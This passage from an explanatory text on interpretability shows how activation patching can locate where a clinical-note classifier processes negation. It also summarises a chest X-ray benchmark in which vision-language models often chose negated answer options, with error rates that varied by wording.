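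If the patched score is −3.1, the effect is only 0.02, so the last layer gets nearly the same information from "patient" with and without the negation. This is consistent with "patient" being a sink. To check, the developer can replace the vector's contribution with its average over unrelated sentences. If the answer still doesn't change, "patient" is a no-op sink. If the score shifts away from "absent" by a similar amount in both sentences, "patient" was shifting the score towards "absent" by a roughly constant amount, and the "she" test should already have revealed a shortcut.

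Running the exchange at every layer shows at which layer the negation reaches "patient". At the input to the first layer, the two sentences differ only in the cue ("no" or "some"). Exchanging "patient" there must therefore give exactly 0 and exchanging the cue must give exactly 1, and any other result means the code has a bug.

Patching between the original cue and its paraphrase can show why a classifier misclassifies the paraphrased sentence. The cue is the third word in both "The patient denies chest pain" and "She has no chest pain". If copying the vector at "denies" into the position of "no" raises classifier B's probability of "absent" from 0.35 to 0.90, B can process a negation at that position, and the error comes from how it represents "no".

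Patching has a problem similar to deletion's, since it creates a mixture of vectors that no real sentence would produce. The effects at different positions also don't have to add up to 1. By the last layer, the classification token has usually absorbed some of the negation, and that part no longer passes through "patient". Partial effects are normal, as in Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-ray experiment.

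### Models that mishandle the negation itself

Classifiers B and C are invented, but medical models do make errors of this kind. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models chest X-rays and asked which of several findings was present. The options included the correct finding, its negation and another finding. For an X-ray showing consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), a model could choose "Consolidation", "No consolidation" or "Atelectasis". The second answer is the opposite of what the X-ray shows.

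On 235 such questions, MedGemma-4B answered 31.5% correctly and the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL 30.2%, slightly worse than guessing among three options. Both chose the negated option 153 times. Fang and colleagues then reworded only that option. The table shows how often each model chose it.

| Wording of the negated option | MedGemma-4B | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No X | 65% | 65% |
| Absence of X | 76% | 60% |
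| X is not present | 53% | **80%** |
| No evidence of X | **91%** | 71% |
| Clear of X | 91% | 56% |

The five wordings mean the same thing, but MedGemma's error rate ranges from 53% to 91% across them. The hardest wording also differs between the two models. MedGemma did much worse with "No evidence of X" than with "No X", although both begin with "No".

The negated option was clearly a major cause of these errors, but some have little to do with negation. When Fang and colleagues replaced the negated option with another positive finding in 210 matched questions, MedGemma's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7% and Qwen's from 30.0% to 46.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 45.7%, perhaps because the negated option had helped it work out which finding the question was about. LLaVA-Med, another medical model, never chose the negated option on the 235 questions.

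The order of the options matters too. In a related test that asked which finding was absent, shuffling the options raised MedGemma's accuracy from 24.1% to 46.9%. That test is harder to interpret because it counts "No edema" as a wrong answer, though many people would accept it.

Changing the answer to "X" whenever MedGemma chose "No X" raised its accuracy on the 235 questions to 96.6%. I wouldn't read much into this figure, because the finding that appeared both with and without a negation was always the correct answer. A program could therefore get every question right without seeing an X-ray.

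These models chose among written options about an image, so their error rates don't carry over to a classifier of clinical notes containing phrases like "no chest pain". The variation between wordings is still a reason to repeat the "no" and "some" test with every cue that appears in the notes. A classifier that handles "denies" correctly may fail on "no evidence of", "absence of" or any other cue.
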